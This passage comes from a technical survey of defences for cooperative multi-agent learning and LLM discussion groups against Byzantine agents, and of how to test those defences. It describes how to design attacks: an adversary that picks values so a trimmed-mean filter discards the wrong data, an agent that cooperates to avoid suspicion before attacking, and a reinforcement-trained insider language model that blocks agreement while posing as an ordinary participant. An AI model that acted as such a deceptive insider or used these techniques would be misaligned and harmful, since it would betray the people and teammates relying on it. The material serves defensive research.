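| Network condition | $(6F+1,0)$-redundant | $(r,r-2F-1)$-redundant, with $r>2F$ |
| Smallest fully linked team for $F=1$ | 8 | 4 |

In the Q-learning paper, $F$ attacks in the first round can give $2F$ agents a false copy, because each attack can mislead both ends of a link. All of those agents may relay it to the same neighbour, and another $F$ attacks in the second round can bring that neighbour's total to $3F$ false copies. An agent therefore needs $6F+1$ routes to be sure of receiving $3F+1$ correct copies.

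So the later paper's requirement is lower mostly because it assumes a weaker attacker. Attacking one link per round, in both directions and over two rounds, counts as four attacked transmissions in the actor-critic paper. With $F=4$, the actor-critic theorem would require nine routes, two more than the Q-learning theorem requires against the same attacker.

If the condition holds, the attack doesn't change which messages the agents accept or what those messages contain, so the agents learn exactly as they would if they ran the same algorithm without an attack. In the Q-learning version, every agent's table converges to the optimal values with probability one. In the actor-critic version, linear estimates converge to their attack-free limits, and the policies converge to the same kind of point as they would without an attack, which may be a poor local optimum. The theorems hold even if the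 attacker keeps changing its targets and its behaviour never settles.

### What the simulations tested

For the Q-learning version, Lee and Panagou simulated ten agents that had to learn which pair of robots to assign to each of six consecutive tasks. Robots $i$ and $j$ complete task $x$ with probability $|i-j|/(|i-j|+x)$ on each attempt. Each pair had a random cost between 0 and 50 for each task. In each round of communication, an attacker corrupted one random link by inserting values of 10,000.

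Agents using FRQD-learning found the optimal pair of robots in all six states. A trimmed-mean baseline found it in only two, those for tasks 2 and 3. For task 1, the baseline chose robots 2 and 9 instead of the optimal pair, robots 1 and 2.

The task is unusually hard for a trimmed mean. Only the robots assigned to a task bear a cost, so for any pair, at least eight of the ten agents have an immediate cost of zero. A filter that discards the highest values therefore tends to discard the affected robots' reports. This probably explains the baseline's mistakes better than the value of 10,000 does. The paper also reports only one set of random costs and doesn't give the total cost of the baseline's wrong choices, so the score of six to two is weak evidence of how much better FRQD-learning would be elsewhere.

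Lee and Panagou tested the actor-critic version on the ten-robot circle task with the attack described earlier. Each robot's reward is the negative of its distance from its assigned place on the circle, with the penalty capped at 2. A new random network replaced the old one every 20 episodes. Under attack, FRAC-MARL earned about the same reward as the original algorithm did without an attack, for both $F=1$ and $F=2$. The trimmed mean and the projection method of Ye and colleagues ended with visibly lower rewards, even though the networks satisfied the robustness condition for projection.

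The results appear only as reward curves, but they suggest that the method works with neural networks, which the convergence theorem doesn't cover. This is plausible because counting copies works the same way whatever the numbers in a message represent.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of checking copies. In these networks every agent has enough routes to every other, so FRAC-MARL averages all ten agents' parameters in each consensus step, while the other methods use only messages from direct neighbours. A fairer test would give the trimmed mean the relayed messages too. The experiments also never exceed the assumed number of attacks, so they don't show how quickly performance declines when the assumption fails.

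### Message costs, dense networks and lying agents

Relaying requires many more messages. An agent with $d$ neighbours sends $d$ messages in the first round and up to $d^2$ in the second. In the ten-robot network for $F=1$, this makes up to 354 messages per consensus step instead of 48. Each message contains the parameters of two neural networks, and the critic alone has about 1,900. The copies must also match exactly, so if agents round the numbers to save bandwidth, they must all round the same way.

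Lee and Panagou build their networks around a core of $r$ agents linked to every other agent, while the remaining agents are linked only to the core. With ten agents, this takes 24 of the 45 possible links for $r=3$ and 42 for $r=7$, the value used in the Q-learning simulation. For $r=3$, the number of links is reasonable even in larger teams, but the core agents carry most of the traffic. The team therefore depends partly on central nodes, which decentralised learning is meant to avoid.

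Checking the condition is much easier than checking robustness. If $A$ is the matrix with a 1 for every linked pair and 0 elsewhere, the entries of $A^2+A$ count the routes of one or two links between each pair. The check takes on the order of $n^3$ operations for $n$ agents, or roughly 125,000 for fifty agents.

Many natural layouts fail the redundancy condition, though. In the earlier line of 70 agents, each linked to the three nearest on either side, agents four places apart have three routes between them, those five apart have two, and those six apart have one. The condition requires a sudden drop in the number of routes, but here the number falls gradually with distance, so the line doesn't satisfy the condition for any $r$, even though it is 3-robust.

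A sparse network can still satisfy it if the designer arranges the agents in groups. Suppose 72 agents form a row of 24 groups of three, with each agent linked to everyone else in its own group and everyone in the groups next to it. Agents two groups apart have three two-link routes between them, one through each agent in the middle group, and agents further apart have no two-link routes. This network is $(3,0)$-redundant, and no agent has more than eight neighbours. It needs 279 links, compared with 204 for the line.

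Digital signatures would often be more efficient. If receivers could reject every altered message, they would need only one valid copy, so $F+1$ routes would be enough to survive $F$ blocked transmissions. Counting identical copies is therefore most useful for devices that can't manage signing keys.

Neither method protects against a lying agent. If agent 5 itself sends 100 to everybody in the earlier example, all four copies that reach agent 1 match, so agent 1 accepts the message and moves to $(0.5+1+1.5+3+100)/5=21.2$. A trimmed mean would still give 1.67. A stubborn agent could control the whole team, as it can with plain averaging.

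A designer also can't cover this case by treating a compromised agent as a set of corrupted links. An agent with $d$ neighbours can falsify at least $d$ transmissions per step, so the actor-critic theorem would require at least $2d+1$ routes between it and some other agent. But every route from the compromised agent starts with one of its own $d$ links, so there are at most $d$ routes.

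## Modelling agents that deviate after training

Once training ends, the agents stop updating their estimates, so an adversarial agent has no local or consensus steps to deviate from. Only the result of the agreed procedure remains. For trained agents this is a joint policy, and for language-model agents it may be a set of rules for discussing a question and settling on an answer. An adversarial agent can deviate only in how it acts and what messages it sends.

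A stubborn agent present during training influences the other agents' estimates, and that influence remains after it leaves. If an agent deviates only after training, the others' policies are already fixed, so removing it also ends its influence on how they act. But filtering messages helps less in this case, because the adversary's actions take effect whether or not the other agents trust it.

### A hidden type for every agent

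*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) models a team whose members don't know which of them might turn against the rest. In a Bayesian game, each player has a type that the others can't see, and the players start with probabilities for the possible types.

Unlike the agents in a networked Markov decision process, these agents all receive the same reward, and each sees only part of the state. Because the reward is shared, there is no need to decide whose private reward should count, the problem that made exact learning impossible in Hairi and colleagues' setting. The honest agents only need to work out who will cooperate.

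At the start of each episode, chance assigns every agent $i$ a type $\theta^i$, which is 0 for a cooperative agent and 1 for an adversary. The types stay fixed until the episode ends. Each agent's trained policy picks an action $a^i$, but the environment receives

$$\bar a^i=\begin{cases}a^i & \text{if }\theta^i=0,\\ \hat a^i & \text{if }\theta^i=1,\end{cases}$$

where $\hat a^i$ comes from the adversary's own policy $\hat\pi$. The adversary knows the types, chooses at the same moment as the others, and tries to minimise the team's reward. Li and colleagues allow one adversary per episode.

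Let $V_\theta(s)$ be the team's expected discounted reward from state $s$ when the types are $\theta$. Some earlier methods plan for the worst case, in which every other agent is an adversary. This makes teams overcautious, since an attacker is unlikely to control everybody. Others plan for the average case and weigh the possible types by their prior probabilities $p(\theta)$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb E_{\theta\sim p(\theta)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi}V_\theta(s)\Big].$$

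Li and colleagues replace $p(\theta)$ with $p(\theta\mid H)$, the probabilities given the agent's history $H$ of observations and actions. The minimum is inside the expectation, so the adversary's policy must be the most harmful one for every assignment of types. The honest policies must be the best available after every history, given what the agents then believe. Policies that meet both conditions form an *ex interim* equilibrium. If the agents keep using the prior, the equilibrium is *ex ante*. Li and colleagues prove that both kinds exist if the sets of agents, states, observations and actions are finite and the policies don't change over time. The equilibrium policies may have to be random.

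### Updating a belief about a teammate

One of the paper's test games shows why beliefs matter. Two agents play 100 rounds, scoring when their actions match in one state and when they differ in the other.

A simplified version has only the first state, one point per match, and a convention that both agents play A. An adversarial partner may know agent 1's policy but not its current action. During training, Li and colleagues use no adversary with probability 0.5, and otherwise choose one agent uniformly at random as the adversary. In a team of two, an honest agent 1 should therefore initially assign probability $0.25/0.75=1/3$ to its partner being an adversary.

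| Agent 1's plan | Points with an honest partner | Points with a worst-case adversary | Average under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume an adversary and choose at random | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Weigh both types by the prior in every round, and so always play A | 100 | 0 | 66.7 |
| Play A until the partner plays B, then choose at random | 100 | 49.5 | 83.2 |

Planning for the average does badly against an adversary here because agent 1 ignores evidence from earlier rounds, since agents never update the prior under the *ex ante* definition. A plan made in advance could still include the instruction "stop trusting a partner that plays B", which would work just as well as updating a belief.

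If honest partners sometimes slip, a single B no longer settles the matter. Suppose an honest partner plays A 95% of the time, while an adversary plays A 40% of the time to avoid suspicion. If $b$ is agent 1's belief that its partner is an adversary, Bayes' rule gives, after the partner plays B,

$$b_{\text{new}}=\frac{0.6\,b}{0.6\,b+0.05\,(1-b)}.$$

After the partner plays A, the two likelihoods are 0.4 and 0.95 instead. Playing A earns agent 1 an average of $0.95(1-b)+0.4b$ points per round, and choosing at random earns 0.5, so agent 1 should stick to the convention if $b$ is below about 0.82.

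| Partner's action | Agent 1's belief afterwards | Agent 1's next move |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.33 | Play A |
| A | 0.17 | Play A |
| A | 0.08 | Play A |
| B | 0.52 | Play A |
| B | 0.93 | Choose at random |

If the partner had played B in the first round, the belief would have risen to 0.86 and agent 1 would have stopped trusting the partner immediately. The adversary gained an extra round of trust by cooperating twice.

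In their main comparison, Li and colleagues prove that, as time goes to infinity, *ex interim* policies do at least as well as *ex ante* ones against a worst-case adversary. The proof assumes that every type has a non-zero prior probability and that the belief converges to the true type. That convergence requires different types to eventually produce different observations. An adversary that cooperates until one decisive moment looks honest until then, and the result doesn't bound the team's loss in a finite episode.

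### How the trained teams performed

An agent can't apply Bayes' rule exactly during deployment because it doesn't know the other agents' policies. Li and colleagues instead train a neural network with memory to predict the types from an agent's history, which is possible because the true types are known during training. The team and the adversary learn at the same time, but the adversary learns faster, so that the team always trains against a nearly worst-case opponent. The method converges with probability one under several assumptions, including that a globally stable equilibrium exists.

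They tested it on the matching game, on a four-agent foraging game with a 12-by-12 grid, and on a StarCraft II battle of four units against three, where one of the four may be an adversary. After training, they froze the team's policies and trained a new adversary to control each agent in turn, with five random seeds. The protected teams came close to the highest reward possible under attack in all three games, and did about as well as ordinary teams when no agent deviated. Averaged over several kinds of attack, including random actions and noisy observations, their reward exceeded the baselines' by about 6% in each of the two simpler games and 25% in StarCraft.

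A StarCraft episode shows a mistake that beliefs can prevent. A team trained with only the prior saw the adversary advance. Two damaged units apparently mistook this for help and retreated, exposing a weaker teammate, which the enemy eliminated. The team with beliefs kept concentrating its fire and protecting its weaker units.

Unlike the policy networks, the belief network had a memory, so some of the improvement may come simply from remembering the episode. A fairer baseline would give the prior-only team a memory too.

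The games also limit what an adversary can do physically. Units in this StarCraft environment can't attack their teammates, and Li and colleagues turned off collisions in the foraging game so that the adversary couldn't block other agents. Like the adversarial policies of Gleave and colleagues, these adversaries do harm mainly by misleading others and refusing to help. A robot that can block a corridor would be harder to defend against, even for a team that had identified it.

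### Learning against a coalition that can hold back

Sun and Wang (August 2026) drop the prior over types in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*. A central policy plans the actions of all agents, but a hidden coalition with fixed membership can replace its own members' actions. The policy keeps learning over $K$ episodes from the states, planned actions and rewards, without observing the actions the agents actually took.

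Whether the team should randomise depends on whether the coalition can see its planned actions. In the matching game, a compromised partner that sees agent 1's planned action can always choose the other one and hold the score to zero, so randomising is useless. If the partner must choose without seeing the plan, agent 1 can guarantee at least half a point per round on average by picking at random. Sun and Wang prove more generally that some deterministic policy is always optimal against a coalition that sees the plan, but that the team may need to randomise against one that doesn't. This fits Li and colleagues' result, since their adversary moves at the same time as the other agents.

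Sun and Wang judge each policy $\pi_k$ by $W(\pi_k)$, the return it would earn against the most harmful coalition behaviour. If $v^*$ is the best such guarantee that any policy offers, and $m_k$ is the expected return given how the coalition really behaves in episode $k$, then

$$\underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^K\big(v^*-W(\pi_k)\big)}_{\text{security regret}}=\underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^K\big(v^*-m_k\big)}_{\text{return regret}}+\underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^K\big(m_k-W(\pi_k)\big)}_{\text{response gap}}.$$

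Suppose the best guarantee is 7, and the team uses a policy that earns 8 in one episode but could earn as little as 3 under a worse attack. Its return regret for that episode is $-1$, so it appears to be doing better than necessary, but the response gap is 5 and the security regret is 4.

The team can't observe the response gap. Suppose robot 1 must go north or south, and robot 2 is compromised. In one world, robot 2 can block only the northern route, and in the other only the southern. If robot 2 never blocks either route, every trip earns 1 in both worlds, and the team can't learn which route is safe. Whatever rule the team follows, in one of the two worlds it will choose the vulnerable route on at least half the trips on average. Sun and Wang use this argument to prove that no algorithm can guarantee security regret that grows more slowly than $K$ against every possible coalition. This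 holds even if the team knows which agent is compromised.

The learner can therefore do well against an attacker that always causes as much harm as it can, because the response gap is then zero and the learner can detect the danger from its rewards. An attacker that behaves well during a trial period and attacks later gives the learner nothing to learn from, so a long record without incidents is weak evidence of security.

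Sun and Wang prove that their algorithm's expected security regret is at most the expected response gap plus a term of order $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$, ignoring logarithms. Here $H$ is the number of steps per episode, $S$ the number of states and $A$ the number of joint actions. The bound for the previous best method of this kind had $S^{3/2}$ in place of $S$.

The bound is far from practical use. With the paper's constants, a team of two agents with two actions each, ten states and ten steps would need about 84 billion episodes before the bound fell below the maximum possible loss. $A$ also doubles with each additional two-action agent, and nobody has given an efficient method for an optimisation step the algorithm relies on. The impossibility result is more useful because it applies to any algorithm.

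### Scoring traffic signals for suspicion

*BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) aims only to identify compromised agents, which Sun and Wang's learner does not do. It monitors a network of traffic lights that has finished training and gives each light a suspicion score. Each light controls one intersection in a simulated city grid and has learned which neighbours' information to use through a method called BayesG.

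The scores combine two kinds of evidence. For the behavioural part, the detector sorts the traffic situations into eight groups and records how each light moves from one combination of situation and action to the next. A light stuck on one phase, for example, produces a much simpler pattern than its neighbours. The other part uses the probability $q^t_{ij}$ with which light $i$ uses its link to neighbour $j$ at time $t$, and measures how far these probabilities depart from a default of 0.2:

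$$k_i=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_{j}\left[q^t_{ij}\ln\frac{q^t_{ij}}{0.2}+(1-q^t_{ij})\ln\frac{1-q^t_{ij}}{0.8}\right].$$

A link adds nothing to $k_i$ if the light uses it with probability 0.2, and about 1.15 if the probability is 0.9. Isolation Forest, an anomaly detector, then repeatedly splits the lights into groups at random. Lights that end up alone after only a few splits are unusual and get high scores.

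Murimi simulated four attacks on 10%, 20% or 30% of the lights. In one, each attacked light always showed the same phase, and in a coordinated version, several attacked lights aimed for the same phase. The other two inverted a light's traffic readings or added noise to them. These two are closer to a hacked sensor than to a deviating agent, because the light still follows its trained policy.

The table gives the average AUC for each attack. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen compromised light scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. The simple check tests only for unusual traffic readings.

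| Attack | 25 lights, combined evidence | 25 lights, simple check | 100 lights, combined evidence | 100 lights, simple check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted readings | 0.636 | 0.620 | 0.571 | 0.628 |
| Noisy readings | 0.488 | 0.511 | 0.541 | 0.607 |
| Fixed phase | 0.592 | 0.337 | 0.905 | 0.705 |
| Coordinated phase | 0.607 | 0.380 | 0.889 | 0.713 |

The detector works well when many lights show what normal behaviour looks like and the attack changes how a light acts. When the attack alters readings, the detector does little better than guessing in most cases, and in the larger grid the simple check beats it. The link probabilities alone had an average AUC of 0.340 there, so they usually rated honest lights as more suspicious than compromised ones.

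The detector's best AUC was 0.982, which it reached under both the fixed and coordinated attacks with 100 lights, 10 of them compromised. Even then, it ranked an average of 1.6 of the 90 honest lights as more suspicious than a given compromised light. When it flagged the ten most suspicious lights under the coordinated attack, about two were honest.

Murimi also gave the detector the true fraction of compromised lights, which set the number to flag at ten. An operator wouldn't have that fraction. If the operator assumed 20% when the truth was 10%, at least half of the flagged lights would be honest. Suspicion scores therefore don't remove the need to assume a limit on the number of adversaries, at least when the detector flags a preset fraction of the ranked lights.

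Once the detector had flagged a light, the system could cut that light's communication links without retraining. Cutting the links did not meet the success criteria Murimi set in advance, and in one test with noisy readings it made traffic significantly worse. This is unsurprising, because a compromised light still controls its intersection after the others stop receiving its messages, and if the light was flagged by mistake, its neighbours lose useful information. An operator could do more by switching a flagged light to a fixed timetable, which would limit its actions as well as its messages.

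### An insider among language models

When language models discuss a question, their messages are the main thing an adversary can manipulate. *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* describes the insider as a decision-maker of the same kind as a reinforcement learner. Its state consists of the conversation it can see, its neighbours' current decisions and their tendencies, such as how easily they change their minds. Its action is a message together with a declared decision. If $\mathcal B$ is the set of honest agents and $y_i^t$ is agent $i$'s decision in round $t$, their disagreement is

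$$\Delta^t=\max_{i,j\in\mathcal B}d(y^t_i,y^t_j),$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two decisions. The insider earns 1 in every round in which $\Delta^t>0$. It can't alter anybody's instructions or memory, and should look like an ordinary participant.

This formulation lets an experimenter optimise and measure disruption of the group. In the experiment, three honest agents based on GPT-4o stood on a line of 21 positions and had ten rounds to gather at the same position. In the comparison group, a neutral agent replaced the insider. The experiment tested ten mixtures of three personalities among the honest agents, with 50 runs of each mixture.

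| Fourth agent | Runs that reached agreement | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 95% | 4.32 |
| Insider following a written instruction | 86% | 4.56 |
| Insider trained by reinforcement learning | 83% | 4.91 |

An insider clearly made agreement less likely. The evidence that training made the insider more effective is weak, since a difference of 3 percentage points between two groups of 500 runs could easily be due to chance. The trained insider was more disruptive than the instructed one for five of the ten mixtures and less disruptive for the other five. With two stubborn agents and one neutral agent, the group agreed more often with either insider than with no insider.

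No position in the task is better than another, so the experiment measures whether an insider can delay agreement but not whether it can lead a group to a wrong answer.

### Filtering answers by the receiver's own judgement

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, study questions that do have a right answer. They count two kinds of agents as Byzantine: adversarial agents, which may break the rules in any way, and faulty agents, which follow the rules but give wrong answers. At most $F$ of each reliable agent's neighbours may be Byzantine. Their defence, Self-Anchored Consensus, adapts the trimmed mean to text:

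1. **Answer.** Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer between 0 and 1 for correctness.
2. **Send.** It sends the answer to its neighbours.
3. **Score.** It scores every answer it receives, ignoring any confidence that the sender claims.
4. **Filter.** Among the answers that it scores below its own, it discards up to $F$ of the lowest.
5. **Refine.** It reads the remaining answers with their scores and writes a new answer, or keeps its old one.

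The agents repeat the last four steps for a set number of rounds. Suppose an agent rates its own answer 0.7 and its neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Of its neighbours' answers, it discards only the one rated 0.2 when $F=1$, and keeps only the one rated 0.9 when $F=3$.

Only low scores count against an answer, so an agent discards at most $F$ messages, while the trimmed mean discards up to $2F$. The network therefore only needs to be $(F+1)$-robust to stay connected after filtering, compared with the $(2F+1)$-robustness that numerical filters usually require. For $F=3$, a fully connected network of seven agents is enough, instead of thirteen.

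Lee and colleagues state that every answer an agent keeps, whether the agent is reliable or faulty, has a score at least as high as the lowest score it gives to any reliable agent's answer. Their proof works only for reliable agents. A faulty agent that scores its own wrong answer at 0.2 will keep an adversary's answer that it scores at 0.3, even if it scores every reliable agent's answer at 0.9. The guarantee also applies to scores, not correctness, so a wrong answer that persuades the agent reading it gets a high score and passes the filter, whatever the value of $F$.

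The main experiments compared the defence with an earlier method that relies on the confidence each sender reports. They used seven agents: four based on a stronger model, two on a weaker one, and one adversary. The adversary gave a weak model's answers and always reported a confidence of 1. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on mathematics problems before and after six rounds in a fully connected network. The last row gives results for three adversaries and no weak agents.

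| Problems | Strong agents, new defence | Weak agents, new defence | Strong agents, reported confidence | Weak agents, reported confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 100 problems | 81 → 78 | 26 → 34 | 81 → 50 | 23 → 49 |
| MATH-500 | 68 → 72 | 42 → 55 | 68 → 47 | 44 → 47 |
| AIME 2025 | 74 → 67 | 67 → 72 | 78 → 0 | 62 → 0 |
| HMMT-25 | 100 → 93 | – | 100 → 10 | – |

Trusting reported confidence severely harmed the strong agents, and scoring answers independently prevented most of the harm. But the attack exploits the older method's trust in reported confidence, which the new defence ignores, so the new defence effectively faced just one more weak model. The experiments include no adversary that writes convincing but wrong arguments to raise its score, which would be the natural attack on this defence.

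Discussion also didn't always help. In the HMMT-25 test, four of the seven agents were strong agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These four answered every question correctly before discussion, so an immediate majority vote would have been right every time. After six rounds with the defence, the majority was right 93.3% of the time. On MATH-500, both strong and weak agents improved. Discussion takes $n(1+2T)$ model calls for $n$ agents and $T$ rounds, which is 91 calls per question in the HMMT-25 test, compared with 7 for an immediate vote.

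### What carries over from consensus learning

All these models still need some limit on who can deviate. Sun and Wang don't limit the size of the coalition, but if it includes everybody, the best guaranteed return may be very low. Private information also remains central, although the agents now hide their type or their reasoning instead of their reward.

The communication graph matters as much as before when agents exchange answers, but less when they act in a shared environment, because a compromised robot can block agents it has no link to.

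Consensus learning also relies on a precise rule for honest updates, so an agent that refuses to average is clearly deviating. Language models have no such rule, which means a participant that won't change its mind may be adversarial or may be right. In the insider experiment, for example, "stubborn" is one of the honest personalities, and three stubborn agents still reached agreement in 90% of runs without an insider.

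Text can't be averaged like parameters. If two agents answer 12 and 18, the average of 15 is probably wrong even if one of the agents is right. A trimmed mean keeps each new value within the range of the honest agents' values, but a language model that reads several answers may write something that none of them contained. The convergence proofs for numerical consensus therefore don't apply.

Counting honest errors as Byzantine behaviour causes a further problem for the limit $F$. In consensus learning, a designer can hope that honest agents follow the formula correctly almost all the time. Language models routinely make mistakes, and Lee and colleagues count an agent that sends a wrong answer as Byzantine. On the 100 MATH problems, the strong agents' initial answers were right about 80% of the time and the weak agents' about 25%. If their errors were independent, more than three of the seven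 agents, including the one adversary, would be Byzantine at the start on about 40% of the questions. The experiments used $F=3$, so errors on hard questions could push the number of Byzantine agents over the limit without a second attacker.

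## Testing a threat model by experiment

A convergence proof covers every adversary within the limits it assumes, but real systems often don't meet its other assumptions. Experiments can test those systems, although each one covers only the attacks it includes. The value of a result depends on the comparison runs, the attacks and the measures.

### Four runs and a reference

The experimenter should fix the threat model before training anything: how many adversaries there are, which steps they change, what they know, and whose rewards count. Otherwise the experimenter can easily keep adjusting the attack until the defence looks good. The next step is to do four kinds of run, ideally with the same random seeds and starting positions. The returns below are invented.

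| Run | Mean return of honest agents | What the comparison gives |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 10 | The level these learners can reach |
| Plain averaging, under attack | 3 | The attack costs 7 points |
| Filter, under attack | 8 | The filter recovers 5 of the 7 |
| Filter, no attack | 9 | The filter itself costs 1 point |

If the second run had returned 9.8, the attack would have been too weak to test anything, and a good result in the third run would have meant little. The fourth run helps explain why the third was still 2 points short, since the team loses one of those points even when nobody attacks.

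Wu and colleagues used all four runs to test their trimmed mean. In the attack-free runs, their Byzantine agents behaved honestly. This keeps the team the same size but changes the correct value, because those agents' rewards now count. In the five-agent example with rewards of 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8, the attack-free team learns 4, while the correct value for agents 2 to 5 alone is 4.75. A trimmed mean that ends at 3.67 under attack is therefore off by 1.08, but an experimenter who compares it with the attack-free run would measure an error of only 0.33.

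A fifth run solves this problem. Agent 1 acts as an adversary, but the experimenter deletes its messages, so the honest agents learn only from one another. The result is what a perfect message filter would achieve. No message filter could recover any remaining loss that comes from agent 1's actions.

### Choosing the attacks

Random noise is a reasonable first test because it resembles a fault. But noise isn't directed at a goal, so a system's surviving it is only weak evidence that the system would survive a deliberate attack.

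Many experiments also use an extreme constant, such as 1,000,000. This is a hard test for plain averaging, but a trimmed mean passes it easily because it discards any value far outside the honest range. It discards a million as easily as a hundred, so for a trimmed mean the test mostly checks that the program sorts numbers correctly.

Suppose agents 2 to 5 estimate the team reward for two actions. Their private rewards are 2, 3, 6 and 8 for action A, and 1, 3, 5 and 7 for action B. Agent 1 is stubborn, the others use a trimmed mean with $F=1$, and the step sizes shrink as before.

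| Agent 1 always sends | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Team's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (correct honest averages) | 4.75 | 4 | A |
| 1,000,000 for both | 5.67 | 5 | A |
| −1,000,000 for both | 3.67 | 3 | A |
| 4 for A and 4.8 for B | 4 | 4.8 | B |

The last attack makes the team choose the worse action, although both numbers are well within the range of honest rewards. It works because agent 1 can decide which honest value the filter discards. While the honest estimates for A are below 4, agent 1's message is the highest, so the filter discards it along with the lowest honest value, and the estimates rise. Above 4 the reverse happens, so the estimates settle at 4.

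Extreme values still cause the largest error in any single estimate. Sending −1,000,000 for A and 1,000,000 for B would also have reversed the choice, but a monitor could easily spot those messages. A good set of attacks should therefore vary both the size and the direction of the error for each parameter. If the threat model allows Byzantine agents, at least one attack should send different messages to different neighbours.

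The hardest attacks use knowledge of the filter. Sun and Wang give a reason to put most of the effort into these attacks. In their setting, a hidden coalition replaces some agents' actions. If the attack in a test comes within $\epsilon$ of the most harmful one possible, the team's worst-case return is at most $\epsilon$ below its return in the test. Experimenters rarely know $\epsilon$, but they can train the attacker for longer and from several starting points. If the damage keeps growing, the attack was not yet close to the worst case.

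### An attack on one agent through its neighbour

Bhowmick and colleagues used this kind of knowledge to design their attacks. In every round, the adversary changes agent 6's messages to try to move agent 0's parameters a fraction $\beta$ of the way towards those of a virtual agent with a harmful policy.

Against plain averaging, the adversary can calculate exactly which message to send. Let $w^0$ and $w^5$ be the parameters of agent 0 and its other neighbour, agent 5, after their local steps, and $w^A$ the virtual agent's. Agent 0 averages three messages, including its own, so the false message is

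$$m=3\left[w^0-\beta\,(w^0-w^A)\right]-w^0-w^5.$$

For example, suppose one parameter is 2 for agent 0, 2.6 for agent 5 and −4 for the virtual agent, with $\beta=0.1$. To move agent 0 to $2-0.1\times6=1.4$, the adversary sends $3\times1.4-2-2.6=-0.4$. The average of 2, 2.6 and −0.4 is 1.4.

The median is harder to attack because the false value must be the middle one. Here it would have to lie between 2 and 2.6, so the adversary can't lower agent 0's parameter. If agent 5 held 1 instead, the adversary could send 1.4 and succeed. With three messages, the adversary can only move agent 0 towards agent 5's value, and no further. This fits the paper's finding that the attack on the median did less damage than the one on the average.

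The soft-medoid did best under both attacks, but neither attack was designed to target it. A fair comparison would also need one that was, such as the small repeated offset described earlier.

The network also weakens the comparison. Agents 1, 4, 6 and 7 have only one neighbour each, so each combines only two messages. Both messages are the same distance from each other, so the soft-medoid gives them equal weight and becomes a plain average. The usual median of two numbers is also their average. The plain average, median and soft-medoid rules are therefore identical for half of the agents.

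Agents 2, 4 and 7 have no path to the other five, so the attack can't reach them, but their rewards still count in the eight-agent average. A second plot shows the average for the five connected agents, which is more informative. Neither average isolates agent 0, whose return the attack was meant to minimise. If every agent's return were 4,000 and only agent 0's fell to 0, the eight-agent average would fall by only 12.5% and the five-agent average by 20%.

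### What to measure

The most important measure is the true return of the honest agents, which the experimenter calculates from their actual rewards. The agents' own estimates can't replace it, because an attack can inflate them. The next table uses invented results for a team in which agent 1 is the adversary and the correct estimate of the honest team's reward is 5.

| Measure | No attack | Under attack |
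|---|---|---|
| Estimates of agents 2 to 5 | 4.9, 5, 5, 5.1 | −10, −10, −10, −10 |
| Largest disagreement | 0.2 | 0 |
| Distance of their mean from the correct estimate | 0 | 15 |
| Return of agent 1 | 10 | 38 |
| Returns of agents 2 to 5 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 6, 4, 2, 0 |
| Mean return of all five | 10 | 10 |
| Mean return of agents 2 to 5 | 10 | 3 |

Under attack, the honest agents agree perfectly on a useless estimate. Measuring disagreement still helps to explain a failure. Large disagreement means the attack has split the team, while small disagreement with a large error means it has probably taken over the team.

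The mean return over all five agents doesn't change, because agent 1's gain offsets the others' loss. Figura and colleagues used this mean as the team's objective in their attack paper. Even the mean over the honest agents doesn't show that agent 5 now earns nothing, so a test should report each agent's return.

When the agents use neural networks, comparing predictions is a better way to measure distance from the correct solution than comparing parameters, because two networks with different parameters can make the same predictions.

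Some measures of error need careful reading. Wu and colleagues use the Bellman error, which compares a critic's forecast with the expected reward plus the discounted next forecast. Their formula uses each agent's private reward instead of the team average, so even a perfect critic has an error. With honest rewards of 2, 3, 6 and 8, the squared error can't fall below 5.69. An increase from 5.69 to 6.69 is only 18%, although the avoidable error has risen from 0 to 1. They also average the error over all previous steps, which makes late failures hard to see. If the error is 0 for 9,000 steps and 10 for the next 1,000, the running average at the end is only 1.

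### A large study of trained teams

Passing one kind of test may be only weak evidence that a team will pass another. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) examined this using about 230,000 hours of GPU time and 18 tasks, in which teams controlled robot hands, quadrotors, traffic lights and power grids.

Their count of 82,620 experiments is the product of five seeds, 18 tasks, 34 choices of training settings and 27 test conditions. They trained each policy once and tested it under all 27 conditions, which implies 3,060 trained policies. One condition had no disturbance. The others covered 13 disturbances to observations, actions or the environment, each tested for robustness and resilience. Robustness is the team's return while the disturbance continues, and resilience is its return after the disturbance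 ends, starting from the state the disturbance left behind.

Teams that performed well without disturbances also tended to cope with mild ones, but the link weakened as the disturbances grew. Robustness didn't reliably carry over from one type of disturbance to another, or from small disturbances of every agent to a larger disturbance of one agent. A claim that a team is "robust" should therefore name the attack and the agents it affected.

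Training settings had a stronger effect than the choice among three learning algorithms in 9 of the 18 tasks. Choosing the best settings for each task raised robustness by an average of 35%. An experimenter who tunes a new defence but leaves the baseline at its default settings could therefore credit the defence with gains that came from tuning. The 35% figure may be somewhat too high, because the settings were chosen using the same kinds of scores that were then reported.

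These results only suggest what might happen in consensus learning, since the disturbances began after training and the agents shared one reward. The action disturbances were also milder than those a Byzantine agent can cause, since it can misbehave at every step. When they affected a single agent, a disruptive policy replaced its normal one only 20% of the time.

Measuring recovery does carry over. Suppose the stubborn agent in the earlier example left after dragging the honest estimates from 2 to −9.94 in 1,000 rounds. Recovery would be slow because the step sizes shrink, and the remaining four agents would need about 1,000 more rounds to halve the error and about 9,000 to cut it to a tenth.

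### Common faults

| Fault | Sign | Better test |
|---|---|---|
| The baseline addresses a different threat | The attack exploits something the baseline's designers never tried to prevent | Add the best defence designed for this threat |
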